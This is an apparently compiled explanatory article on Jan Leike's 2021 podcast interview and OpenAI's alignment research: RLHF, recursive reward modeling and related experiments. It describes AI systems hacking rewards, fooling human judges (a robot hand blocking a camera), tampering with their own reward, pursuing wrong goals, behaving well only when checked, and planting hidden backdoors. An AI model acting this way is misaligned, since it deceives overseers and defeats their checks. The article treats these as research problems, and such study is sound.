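# Jan Leike's 2021 interview on OpenAI's alignment research (Towards Data Science Podcast)

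## The 2021 interview and its background

*AI alignment at OpenAI* is a 65-minute interview with Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time. Jeremie Harris conducted the interview for the Towards Data Science Podcast, which released it as episode 96 on 29 September 2021. OpenAI is the American company that built the language model GPT-3. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people it works for intend.

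At the time, OpenAI was selling access to a model that wrote fluent text but often failed to follow simple instructions. Leike's approach to such problems was to have people judge an AI system's behavior and train the system on those judgments. This approach leaves open what to do when the work becomes too difficult for people to judge on their own, a harder question that was the focus of much of his research before and after the interview.

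### Harris, his show and the chapter list

Towards Data Science is a publication on the blogging platform Medium with more than 20 million views a month, according to Penguin Random House's author biography *Jeremie Harris*. Harris started out in physics, but left a doctorate and worked on several start-ups, including SharpestMinds, a mentoring business for people entering machine learning, according to The Gradient's *Realistic Alignment and AI Policy* (2023). By April 2022, when he was a guest on SuperDataScience's *AGI*, he had also co-founded an AI safety company called Mercurius. That autumn, he gave his company's name as Gladstone AI when introducing a guest in Towards Data Science's *New Research* (2022).

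Harris himself worried about advanced AI, and his notes to the Leike episode begin by warning that even a slight mismatch between a sufficiently advanced system's motives and human values "could be hazardous". In the dozen episodes before Leike's, the podcast had carried interviews with Brian Christian, who wrote a popular history of alignment research, and with the safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Daniel Filan. It had also run an hour-long interview with Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought fears of an AI catastrophe were misplaced. The show ended in October 2022 after 131 episodes, the last of which was about the future of AI and its risks.

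Harris split the Leike episode into thirteen chapters. The lengths below come from subtracting one start time from the next.

| Chapter | Starts at | Length (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|
| Intro | 0:00 | 1:35 |
| Jan's background | 1:35 | 5:35 |
| Timing of scalable solutions | 7:10 | 9:20 |
| Recursive reward modeling | 16:30 | 8:00 |
| Amplification of misalignment | 24:30 | 6:30 |
| Community focus | 31:00 | 1:55 |
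| Wireheading | 32:55 | 8:35 |
| Arguments against the democratization of AIs | 41:30 | 8:00 |
| Differences between capabilities and alignment | 49:30 | 1:45 |
| Research to focus on | 51:15 | 10:30 |
| Formalizing an understanding of personal experience | 1:01:45 | 2:19 |
| OpenAI hiring | 1:04:04 | 0:58 |
| Wrap-up | 1:05:02 | 0:15 |

Recursive reward modeling, Leike's main proposal, uses AI assistants trained on easier tasks to help people judge outputs on harder ones, then repeats the process for still harder tasks. Wireheading occurs when an AI system takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task.

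No transcript of the interview appears to be public. The chapter list gives the topics, their order and roughly how long Leike and Harris spent on each, but not who argued what. "Arguments against the democratization of AIs" could refer to arguments Leike made, or to ones Harris raised and Leike rejected. "Amplification of misalignment" is probably about the worry that small errors grow as recursive reward modeling is repeated, but the only evidence for this is that it comes right after the chapter on that method. The chapter title about personal experience is also ambiguous. A chapter's length is weak evidence of emphasis, since a long chapter may include a long question. The episode description is in Harris's voice throughout, so its account of why alignment matters is his.

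Leike has given his views on most of these subjects in papers and interviews from other years, but what he thought at those times may differ from what he told Harris.

### Language models and reinforcement learning

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. To write, it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

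Training works on the same numbers. The developers run the model over a very large body of text and compare its probabilities with the words that really followed. For a text x₁, x₂, … xₙ the penalty is

−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)],

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the model gave to the second word after seeing the first. If the model gave the correct word a probability of one half, that word adds about 0.7 to the penalty; if it gave one in a hundred, 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to bring the total down.

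GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. In an earlier episode of Towards Data Science, Harris described it as about ten times the size of the next largest system and cited estimates that it cost as much as $5 million to train. GPT-3 could translate, write code and answer questions, although OpenAI had trained it only to continue text.

The penalty above doesn't measure whether a continuation is useful to the person who typed the prompt. OpenAI drew the same distinction in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced GPT-3's successor, InstructGPT. It said it had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of internet text, not to safely do the task a user wants. In one of its examples, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with more requests of the same kind, for the theory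 of gravity, the theory of relativity and the big bang. This is quite sensible as a continuation, because on the internet a line like that could easily come from a list of exercises. OpenAI picked this example to make a point, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed in this way.

Users could work around the problem by writing the prompt so that the natural continuation was the answer they wanted, usually with a few solved examples at the start. When OpenAI (2020) opened its service to customers, it presented this as a way to "program" the model, and added that success varied with the complexity of the task. Making a model larger does not in itself teach it to do what its user wants, according to the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

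Reinforcement learning uses a score to train a program, whereas a language model learns from text. The program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training changes the agent's behaviour to raise its expected total reward, usually written as the average value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Programs trained this way had mastered Go and many Atari video games by 2021. In a game, the points or the final result can serve as the reward, but outside games somebody has to supply one.

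In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike used two cases to explain why that is difficult. In the first, OpenAI trained an agent to race a boat in a video game that gave points for hitting targets along the track. The targets kept reappearing in a small lagoon, so the agent circled there collecting points and never finished the race. This is reward hacking, scoring well on the reward without doing what was wanted. The second case was move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. No human would have played it, and in Leike's telling it turned the game. Both programs behaved surprisingly, but AlphaGo was rewarded for the real goal, winning, while the boat agent was rewarded for points rather than for finishing the race. Forbidding surprising behaviour would have ruled out move 37 too, and Leike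 saw this as a reason to work on the reward.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines the two techniques. People compare a model's outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from their judgments to score outputs. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce outputs that score highly.

### Leike's path to OpenAI

Leike studied mathematics and computer science in Germany and worked on software verification. Around 2012 he became interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He did his doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, who devised a mathematical model called AIXI.

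AIXI is an idealised reinforcement learning agent. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its environment, takes a weighted average of their predictions, then searches all the sequences of actions open to it and takes the best. Nobody can build it, since it would have to run infinitely many programs, but researchers can prove theorems about it. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that his thesis had shown AIXI not to be optimal in any objective sense, because its behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice of which universal computer the hypothetical programs run on. He also studied a variant that acts optimally in the long run, though with no guarantee of how long that takes.

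Looking back in 2019, Leike thought the model was useful for picturing where AI might be heading, but that he had got lost in technical details that mattered for little besides publication. By the time he finished, neural networks trained by reinforcement learning were playing Atari games and Go, though existing theory suggested that such systems should hardly work. He could experiment on these systems, so he changed his methods.

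After a short postdoctoral stay at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which 80,000 Hours mentions in introducing a later interview, he joined the AI company DeepMind in London. There he worked with OpenAI researchers, among them Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, on a 2017 paper that taught agents from human comparisons of short video clips. In a short autobiography, Foresight Institute's *Jan Leike*, he describes his time at DeepMind as the period when he prototyped RLHF. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, recorded his short version of the problem: give a powerful system an objective that is easy to specify, and "you get what you specified but not what you wanted". (The Harris there is Keiran Harris, a podcast producer.)

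By late 2019 Leike led DeepMind's agent alignment team, one of three groups in its technical AGI safety team. He held that safety could not be added at the end, and that people working on alignment should be inside the project that builds AGI. Consistent with that view, he joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, as AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) records, and became its head of alignment. Christiano had already helped set up the alignment effort there, and wrote in a reply to *Do you still think that people interested in alignment research should apply to work at OpenAI?* that the team still existed under Leike.

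### Access to GPT-3, and what OpenAI had published by September 2021

The eight minutes on democratization touch on a dispute that involved OpenAI, Leike's employer. A company that has trained a powerful model can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. Or it can keep the weights and offer access through an API, which lets customers send text to the company's machines and receive text back.

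OpenAI had both released and withheld model weights. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse and released larger versions in stages. Having seen no significant misuse, it then published all the weights. OpenAI (2024) later described this history to the US government. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3. Customers had to apply for access, and OpenAI reviewed each application built on the model before it could go live, looking at who would use it, how open-ended it was and how its developers planned to handle abuse.

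The company gave three reasons for this arrangement. API revenue would pay for research, the models were so large that few outside big companies could run them anyway, and OpenAI could cut off a harmful customer but could not recall published weights. The third is a real safety argument that does not depend on the first. But the policy OpenAI defended as safer also earned it money, which is a reason to examine the argument closely. OpenAI later acknowledged the benefits of open weights, which let academics study a model's internals and let users run the model on their own devices and adapt it.

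EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published the weights of its GPT-Neo models in March 2021 and those of GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in June. These models were far smaller than GPT-3, so in September the strongest openly available models were still weaker than the strongest restricted ones.

Although access to GPT-3 was restricted, developers were using it in more than 300 applications by March 2021, according to OpenAI figures reported in VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. OpenAI (2020) had also announced the previous September that it was licensing the technology to Microsoft. There was still a waiting list when the Leike episode came out. OpenAI (2021) removed it seven weeks later, on 18 November, and credited progress on safeguards.

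The episode also came out between two pieces of research from Leike's team. A paper Leike co-wrote on summarizing whole books with human feedback appeared about a week before the episode. Harris gave no recording date, so he and Leike may have talked before the paper was out. OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022, four months after the episode.

He could have been discussing the models, though. OpenAI had released an early version of InstructGPT in beta on its API in January 2021, and used customers' prompts to that version to train the later one. When the interview came out, customers had been trying instruction-following models for about eight months, but GPT-3 was still the default on the API.

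## The argument for recursive reward modeling and the objections to it

The instruction-following models that customers tried in 2021 had learned only from demonstrations, which are answers that hired contractors (labelers) wrote. For the version it announced in January 2022, OpenAI also used the labelers' judgments of the model's own answers. This method is reward modeling, and Leike's recursive proposal repeats it at several levels.

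### Reward modeling step by step

For *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which Leike worked on at DeepMind, contractors watched pairs of clips of simulated robots and picked the clip in which "better things happen". With a hopping robot, they favored the clip where it moved further right and used height to break ties. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI sped this up for InstructGPT by having labelers rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and nine gives 36.

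These judgments train the reward model, a language model altered to output a single number, the score, for a prompt and an answer. For each pair, training tries to reduce the loss

−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here r₁ is the score of the answer the labeler preferred and r₂ is the score of the other one. The function σ turns the difference r₁ − r₂ into the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so even an ideal reward model would often be wrong about a particular labeler's choice.

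Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to write answers that score highly, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. For a prompt x and an answer y, it maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was. The logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points.

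The reward model has seen only a limited range of texts, so the penalty keeps the main model close to that range, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the penalty as a typical part of RLHF, but it may not help much. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a large reward model stood in for the human judges while other models trained against an imperfect copy of its judgments. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. For any given amount of drift, it did not improve the score from the stand-in judge, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

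Learning the reward separately saves a lot of human work. Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of attempts, but people have to judge only a sample of them. The judges also don't have to be able to do the task themselves. In his December 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, the nearest full transcript from before the Harris episode, Leike said he could tell from a video whether an agent had done a backflip, though he couldn't do one himself.

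### Work that people cannot judge

Evaluators do have to be able to tell whether the system did the task, however. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early experiment in which people watched a robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to block the camera's view of the object, which looked like a grasp on video even though the hand wasn't holding anything. The researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues.

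They could do so because anyone can understand what a grasp is and see on a closer look that this wasn't one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) lists cases where a closer look would not be enough: raw machine code, a folded protein, the internal activity of a neural network, or a new gene in an ecosystem, whose effects take time to appear. In these cases reward modeling still trains a system to produce whatever people approve of, but their approval is weak evidence of the work's quality.

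Their answer was recursive reward modeling, in which each assistant helps people judge and train a more capable system, which can then assist in turn. One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging its work directly would mean reading every novel in full. An assistant could instead summarize the plot, describe how the characters develop and check the spelling, all of which is easier than writing a novel. The assistant needs training too, and Leike and colleagues would use reward modeling for that as well. They don't work out the next level down, but it might go like this:

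1. People read single chapters and judge summaries of them. This trains a chapter assistant.
2. People use the chapter summaries to judge summaries of the whole plot, which they couldn't otherwise check without reading the book. This trains a plot assistant.
3. People use the plot summaries, along with reports on characters and style, to judge novels. This trains the novelist.

Only the judging is split up. The novelist still writes the whole book and can do it in ways nobody thought of. A final reward model learns to predict what the people and assistants would have concluded together, so that all the assistants don't have to run on every draft.

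Leike gave the Future of Life Institute a more practical example, an agent that designs computer chips. No expert could take in the whole design, but an expert can list what matters, such as speed and heat, and train a helper to report on each. If the heat report is too hard to judge, the expert breaks it down further until each piece is simple enough to judge directly. Leike expected experts to write these breakdowns by hand, perhaps three to five levels deep. The breakdown also has to be complete. Leike and colleagues warned that the agent may change unchecked aspects of the result in any direction.

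In 2019 Leike described recursive reward modeling as an idea that nobody had yet implemented. A good test needed a task too hard for people to judge alone but easy enough for the AI systems of the time, and few tasks were both. He considered chess, with a helper that colored the threatened squares so that a weak player could recognize checkmate, but thought researchers could learn as much from easier experiments.

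### Is judging easier than doing?

The proposal depends on an assumption that Leike and colleagues stated openly: for many important tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If so, each assistant's job is easier than that of the system it helps to judge, and the chain of assistants leads down to tasks that people can handle alone. If not, the assistant has to be about as capable as the system it helps to judge, and people can judge the assistant no more easily than the system.

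Part of their case came from computer science. Finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start can take a very long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are like this. An assistant extends what people can check. A person working alone can only ask whether a plan looks good, but with an assistant that searches for flaws, they can ask whether the plan survives every objection. In logical notation, the condition is ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning there is a plan x that passes for every objection y. Each further level of assistance adds another "for every" or "there is", and together these levels cover a very wide range of problems. The comparison is loose, however, because "every objection" assumes that the assistant never misses the decisive one.

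Leike gave more everyday reasons in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, a post from December 2022. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers can assess staff in far less time than the work takes. His most detailed example was peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But even two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 63% of the time. Committees can also agree and be wrong, and Leike claimed only that reviewers can judge what belongs at NeurIPS, which may differ from what advances science.

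He also argued that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, human researchers would be in trouble anyway, since nobody could recognize a solution that someone else had found. This is true, but it only shows that the consequences would be bad if judging were no easier, which isn't evidence that it is easier.

Leike himself listed several exceptions to the claim that checking work is easier than doing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Answering a yes-or-no question is no harder than checking the answer, although in 2018 he and his colleagues thought that asking for an explanation as well would fix this. In 2019 he doubted that recursive reward modeling suited moral philosophy, because he didn't know how anyone would tell whether a new moral view was an improvement.

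Deliberately hidden flaws are a more serious exception. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. Reviewers also can't test code that might be dangerous to run, and Leike thought rewriting such code from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

Effects that are slow to appear cause similar problems. Leike discussed a hypothetical system that predicts human biology very well but can't explain its predictions. It designs a drug, and the trials go well but are too short to reveal a side effect that takes many years to develop. People with assistants would then be no better at judging drugs than the system is at designing them, and Leike accepted that recursive reward modeling would work badly here. For such cases, he proposed discarding any work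 that came without evidence people could check. This is safe but can lose a lot of value, because some of the discarded work will be good.

Most of Leike's favorable examples involve products or performances that nobody designed to fool the judge. Judging is harder when sellers can profit from fooling buyers. Leike himself noted that the market for nutritional supplements is full of poor products because few buyers can test them in a laboratory. Reinforcement learning is closer to the supplement market because it searches for whatever the judges reward, as it did with the robot hand, and can find their blind spots without any intention to deceive. Even if judging is easier than doing on average, it can still fail on the outputs that reinforcement learning finds.

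By January 2026 Leike was working at the AI company Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that his team had spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on work that people can't reliably judge unaided. He said they had made little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers. He didn't know why, but his best guess was that their methods had little to add because careful reasoning doesn't help much on the tasks of this kind that they had answers to check against.

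### Errors that grow from level to level

Even if the assumption holds, a good but imperfect assistant's mistakes would affect people's judgments. Those judgments train the next system, which may turn out a little worse. Leike and colleagues called this an important open question in 2018, and in 2019 Leike said they had not done much work on it.

A simple formula shows what the answer depends on. It is an illustration, not a result of Leike's:

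error(next) = a × error + b.

Here a is how strongly errors at one level carry over to the next, and b is the new error that each level adds. In the table, the starting error and b are both 1%.

| Levels added | Error if a = 0.5 | Error if a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 9.9% |

When a is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a), which is 2% in the first case. When a is above 1, the error keeps growing with each level and would be about 32% after ten.

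Leike and colleagues hoped to keep errors from growing by using several assistants at once, or by training some to look for the others' mistakes. People also catch some errors themselves. If an assistant reports a bug that isn't there, a programmer can look at the line and dismiss the report. But if the assistant misses a bug, the programmer may never look at that line. So an assistant that reports too many bugs is probably safer than one that reports too few.

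In July 2023, Daniel Filan put a harder version of the objection to Leike on AXRP. An assistant might learn to write criticism that only sounds good. People working with it would then get better at spotting what sounds wrong rather than what is wrong, and would train the next assistant accordingly. Because these errors are all biased in the same way, using more assistants of the same kind wouldn't cancel them out. Leike agreed the concern was valid and said researchers should measure the effect. They could deliberately train a deceptive model and see whether the oversight caught it. This would test the oversight, but only against the kinds of deception that researchers know how to produce.

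Leike also lowered his goal for the method. In 2018 he and his colleagues wanted techniques that would keep working for systems far beyond human ability. By December 2022 he was writing that recursive reward modeling wouldn't scale indefinitely and only had to scale far enough to supervise AI systems doing alignment research. In a February talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) said that judging gets worse at higher levels, but agreed with a listener that even one level of assistance would help a lot. This is a good but limited reply to the amplification objection. With a at 1.2, one added level raises the error only to 2.2%. But the plan depends on a short chain being enough for alignment research, and in the same talk Leike said that knowing which tasks an assistant can be trusted with was one of the core difficulties. A system might learn to recognize tasks too hard for its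 judges to check, and stop acting as intended on those.

### Wireheading

In ordinary reward hacking, the scoring works as designed but rewards the wrong thing. Leike told the Future of Life Institute about an agent playing the Atari game Hero, in which players earn points for shooting spiders. The reward model gave a high score whenever a shot seemed about to hit. The agent learned to stand next to a spider, start shooting and turn away, so that the spider survived and the agent could repeat the trick. People who keep watching during training can correct this by marking the trick as worthless, which the reward model then learns. The agent's score can keep rising while its real performance in the game collapses if the reward model stops learning.

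In wireheading, an agent interferes with the scoring process itself. Leike and colleagues called this reward tampering and listed what an agent might interfere with: the human feedback, the information the reward model receives, the program that computes the score, or the place in memory that stores it. Their example was Super Mario World, where a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. A more accurate reward model doesn't prevent this, because the agent bypasses it. The defense is mostly computer security, and in 2018 they thought careful engineering might be enough, since the known examples were rather contrived.

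The line between the two can be thin. The robot hand left the software alone, but it did block the judges' view.

Leike and colleagues also described a way to remove the incentive. If an agent predicts the results of its plans before acting, one of those plans may be to rewrite the scoring program so that it always shows the maximum. An agent built to maximize the future reading would choose that plan. Leike and colleagues' alternative is for the agent to score each predicted future with its current reward model, which would give a low score to a future with a rewritten program and an unfinished task. This works only if the reward model gives sensible scores to situations that have never happened, which is where learned models are least reliable. It also requires an agent that plans in this way, and the reinforcement learning method OpenAI used for InstructGPT involves no such planning.

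### Learning the wrong goal

Even a perfect, tamper-proof reward might not produce the right goal. During training, a system can pick up a different goal that happens to earn the same reward, and pursue it once circumstances change. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem.

In *What is inner alignment?*, an undated essay whose argument reappears in his December 2022 post, Leike described the best demonstration he had seen, a 2021 experiment by Koch, Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to reach a gem that was always yellow in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red gem and a yellow star, it consistently went for the star. The agent couldn't tell from its training whether the color or the shape mattered, so the choice was reasonable enough. Leike worried that a system in this position can be very good at pursuing the wrong thing. He imagined a language model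 that learns to play new board games from written rules. If someone describes a game in an unfamiliar way, the model might misunderstand how to win and then play skillfully for the wrong goal.

He replied that this reduces to problems reward modeling has to solve anyway. As long as people have a reward they trust in the new situation, they can see that the system is going wrong and retrain it. This requires reliable ways to judge its behavior in use and to notice when circumstances have changed. Where mistakes would be serious, they also need a way to keep the system out of danger until the retraining is done. In the December 2022 post he added that people should never stop supervising, so that a capable system always has some chance of being checked.

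The reply is convincing for mistakes like the maze agent's, which are easy to see and do little harm. It is much weaker if a system behaves well whenever it is likely to be checked, because then nobody sees a reason to retrain it. It also gives no independent protection, since it relies on people and their assistants being able to tell good behavior from bad, which the rest of the argument also assumes.

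Leike regarded inner alignment as an open question in 2019, and in December 2022 he had yet to see a convincing demonstration of it in language models. By January 2026, developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which some researchers had expected to produce deceptive systems with goals of their own. Leike wrote that several models had shown worrying behavior, but that developers had so far corrected it with fairly simple training. But people could still read and understand what those models produced, and he said the problem of aligning models whose actions people can't understand was still unsolved.

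## Experiments on human feedback and AI-assisted evaluation

By September 2021, Leike's team at OpenAI had identified summarizing novels as a suitable test for recursive reward modeling. Anyone can judge a summary of a page, but they would normally have to read a whole novel to judge a summary of it.

### Summarizing whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to work through a book in stages:

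1. A fixed rule cuts the book into passages short enough for the model to read.
2. The model summarizes each passage in about a fifth to a tenth of its length. It also sees its summaries of earlier passages, for context.
3. The program joins ten or so of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result.
4. The process repeats until one summary is left.

At each level, labelers wrote example summaries and then compared pairs of summaries written by the model. They checked each summary only against the text the model had been given, which at higher levels was a series of summaries, so they never had to read the book. Collecting the same data from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

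For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, and human summaries sometimes got these scores too. On average, though, the model's summaries scored much lower than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

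The results for the recursion itself were mixed. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary built from them did about as well as one trained at every level. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes carried over into later summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and described this as a marriage proposal. A labeler at the next level saw only the summary, so they couldn't have caught the mistake.

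The experiment also differs from what Leike and his colleagues proposed in 2018. Their plan was to split up only the judging, whereas Wu and colleagues split up the work too. They counted their experiment as recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are seen as help for the judge. That seems fair, but the experiment shows only that people can train a model on a long task piece by piece, not that assistants can help people judge something the model made in one go.

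### InstructGPT and its cost in other abilities

InstructGPT tested whether ordinary reward modeling would work on paying customers' varied requests. It involved no recursion, since most of its answers were short enough for labelers to judge directly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that about 40 contractors supplied the human data.

| Stage | Prompts | What happens |
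|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | about 13,000 | GPT-3 learns to imitate answers that labelers wrote |
| Rankings | about 33,000 | A reward model learns which answers labelers prefer |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | The main model learns to write answers that score highly |

Labelers preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, labelers chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

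In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called the hundredfold difference in size "absolutely wild" and said that even a fivefold difference would have amazed him. He took it as a sign that language models already had abilities that a little training could bring out. He said the training took about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 episodes (attempts at a prompt), and that people could label that many episodes by hand. He was probably counting rankings when he gave the 50,000 figure, since 33,000 rankings of at least four answers each already contain about 200,000 pairs.

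The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing needed for GPT-3's original training.

But the training made the model worse at some other things. Its scores fell on tests of reading comprehension and common sense, and on translation from French to English. OpenAI's researchers called this an "alignment tax" and worried that it would tempt developers to use less aligned models. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't fix it. What worked better was to keep training the model on some of GPT-3's original text during reinforcement learning, by adding this term to the objective:

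γ × average of log π(x),

where x is a piece of the original text, π(x) is the probability the model gives it, and γ sets how much this counts. This removed most of the loss without making labelers like the answers any less. The model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

One chapter of the interview covered the difference between capabilities and alignment. InstructGPT's results suggest that the two can be measured separately, since labelers' ratings rose while some test scores fell. They are harder to separate in practice, because a model that follows customers' instructions is a more useful product whether or not it has any new knowledge. A company therefore has commercial reasons to do this kind of alignment work. Following instructions also doesn't make a model safe. InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but much more when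 prompted to be toxic.

### Help with finding flaws

In the next experiments, a model helped people evaluate text. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked labelers to list everything wrong with short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labelers who saw eight criticisms written by a model found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. When the same model had also written the summaries, labelers found fault with 54% of them working alone and 78% with help.

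People might accept whatever an assistant suggests, so a longer list of flaws isn't necessarily a better one. To check, the team had some labelers write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the assistant's help and 27% without it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without it. The assistant therefore seems to have helped labelers find real flaws, although the largest increase was in minor ones.

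The researchers also asked whether a model can recognize a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. They had the model write two answers and choose one using its own estimate of whether each was flawed. They then chose again using its written criticisms, which people had checked. On the summaries, the model's estimates led to better choices than its criticisms did, so the criticisms left out some of what the model could detect. Leike found this gap surprisingly small, but it didn't shrink in larger models, which worried him.

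The study's main weakness is that the task was easy. Labelers needed ten minutes at most, and could have found many of the flaws by reading more carefully. Leike thought the 50% gain was more impressive because the task was easy, but he also suggested that the labelers might not have been very careful. If so, the assistant may have compensated more for inattention than for a lack of ability.

Two years later, OpenAI took on a harder task by training a model called CriticGPT to review computer code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described the bug. They then ranked several criticisms of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which criticisms had found it. OpenAI used their rankings to train the critic through RLHF.

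On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience programming in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. The model reported more nonexistent bugs than they did. People working with the model wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than the model's, so they helped mainly by removing its mistakes.

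The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without the critic, second labelers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly favors the critic because it selected which answers people reviewed, although finding suspicious answers is also part of an assistant's purpose.

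McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training a code-writing model on the assisted judgments would improve its code, because this would have been too expensive. They called their method only the first step of recursive reward modeling, and didn't know when a second step would make sense or whether it would work.

There is also evidence that AI assistance can mislead raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with an AI assistant. When they saw the assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the cases it had got wrong. Other experiments in the same paper found no such over-reliance on the assistant, so the way an assistant presents its help seems to matter.

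### Weak models supervising strong ones

Assistants improve the judge. A different hope is that a strong model will learn what its judge meant even from flawed judgments. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small model in place of the human. The small model labeled examples, making many mistakes, and a much larger model trained on those labels. The team then compared the large model with a copy trained on the correct labels:

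share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the small supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the copy trained on correct labels gets 90%, which is the ceiling. A student that gets 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers exactly, including the mistakes, would have recovered none of it.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. The students were partly copying their supervisor's mistakes, so the team added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. This raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%.

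The students did much worse on reward modeling for ChatGPT, the task closest to Leike's program, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues, including Leike, concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

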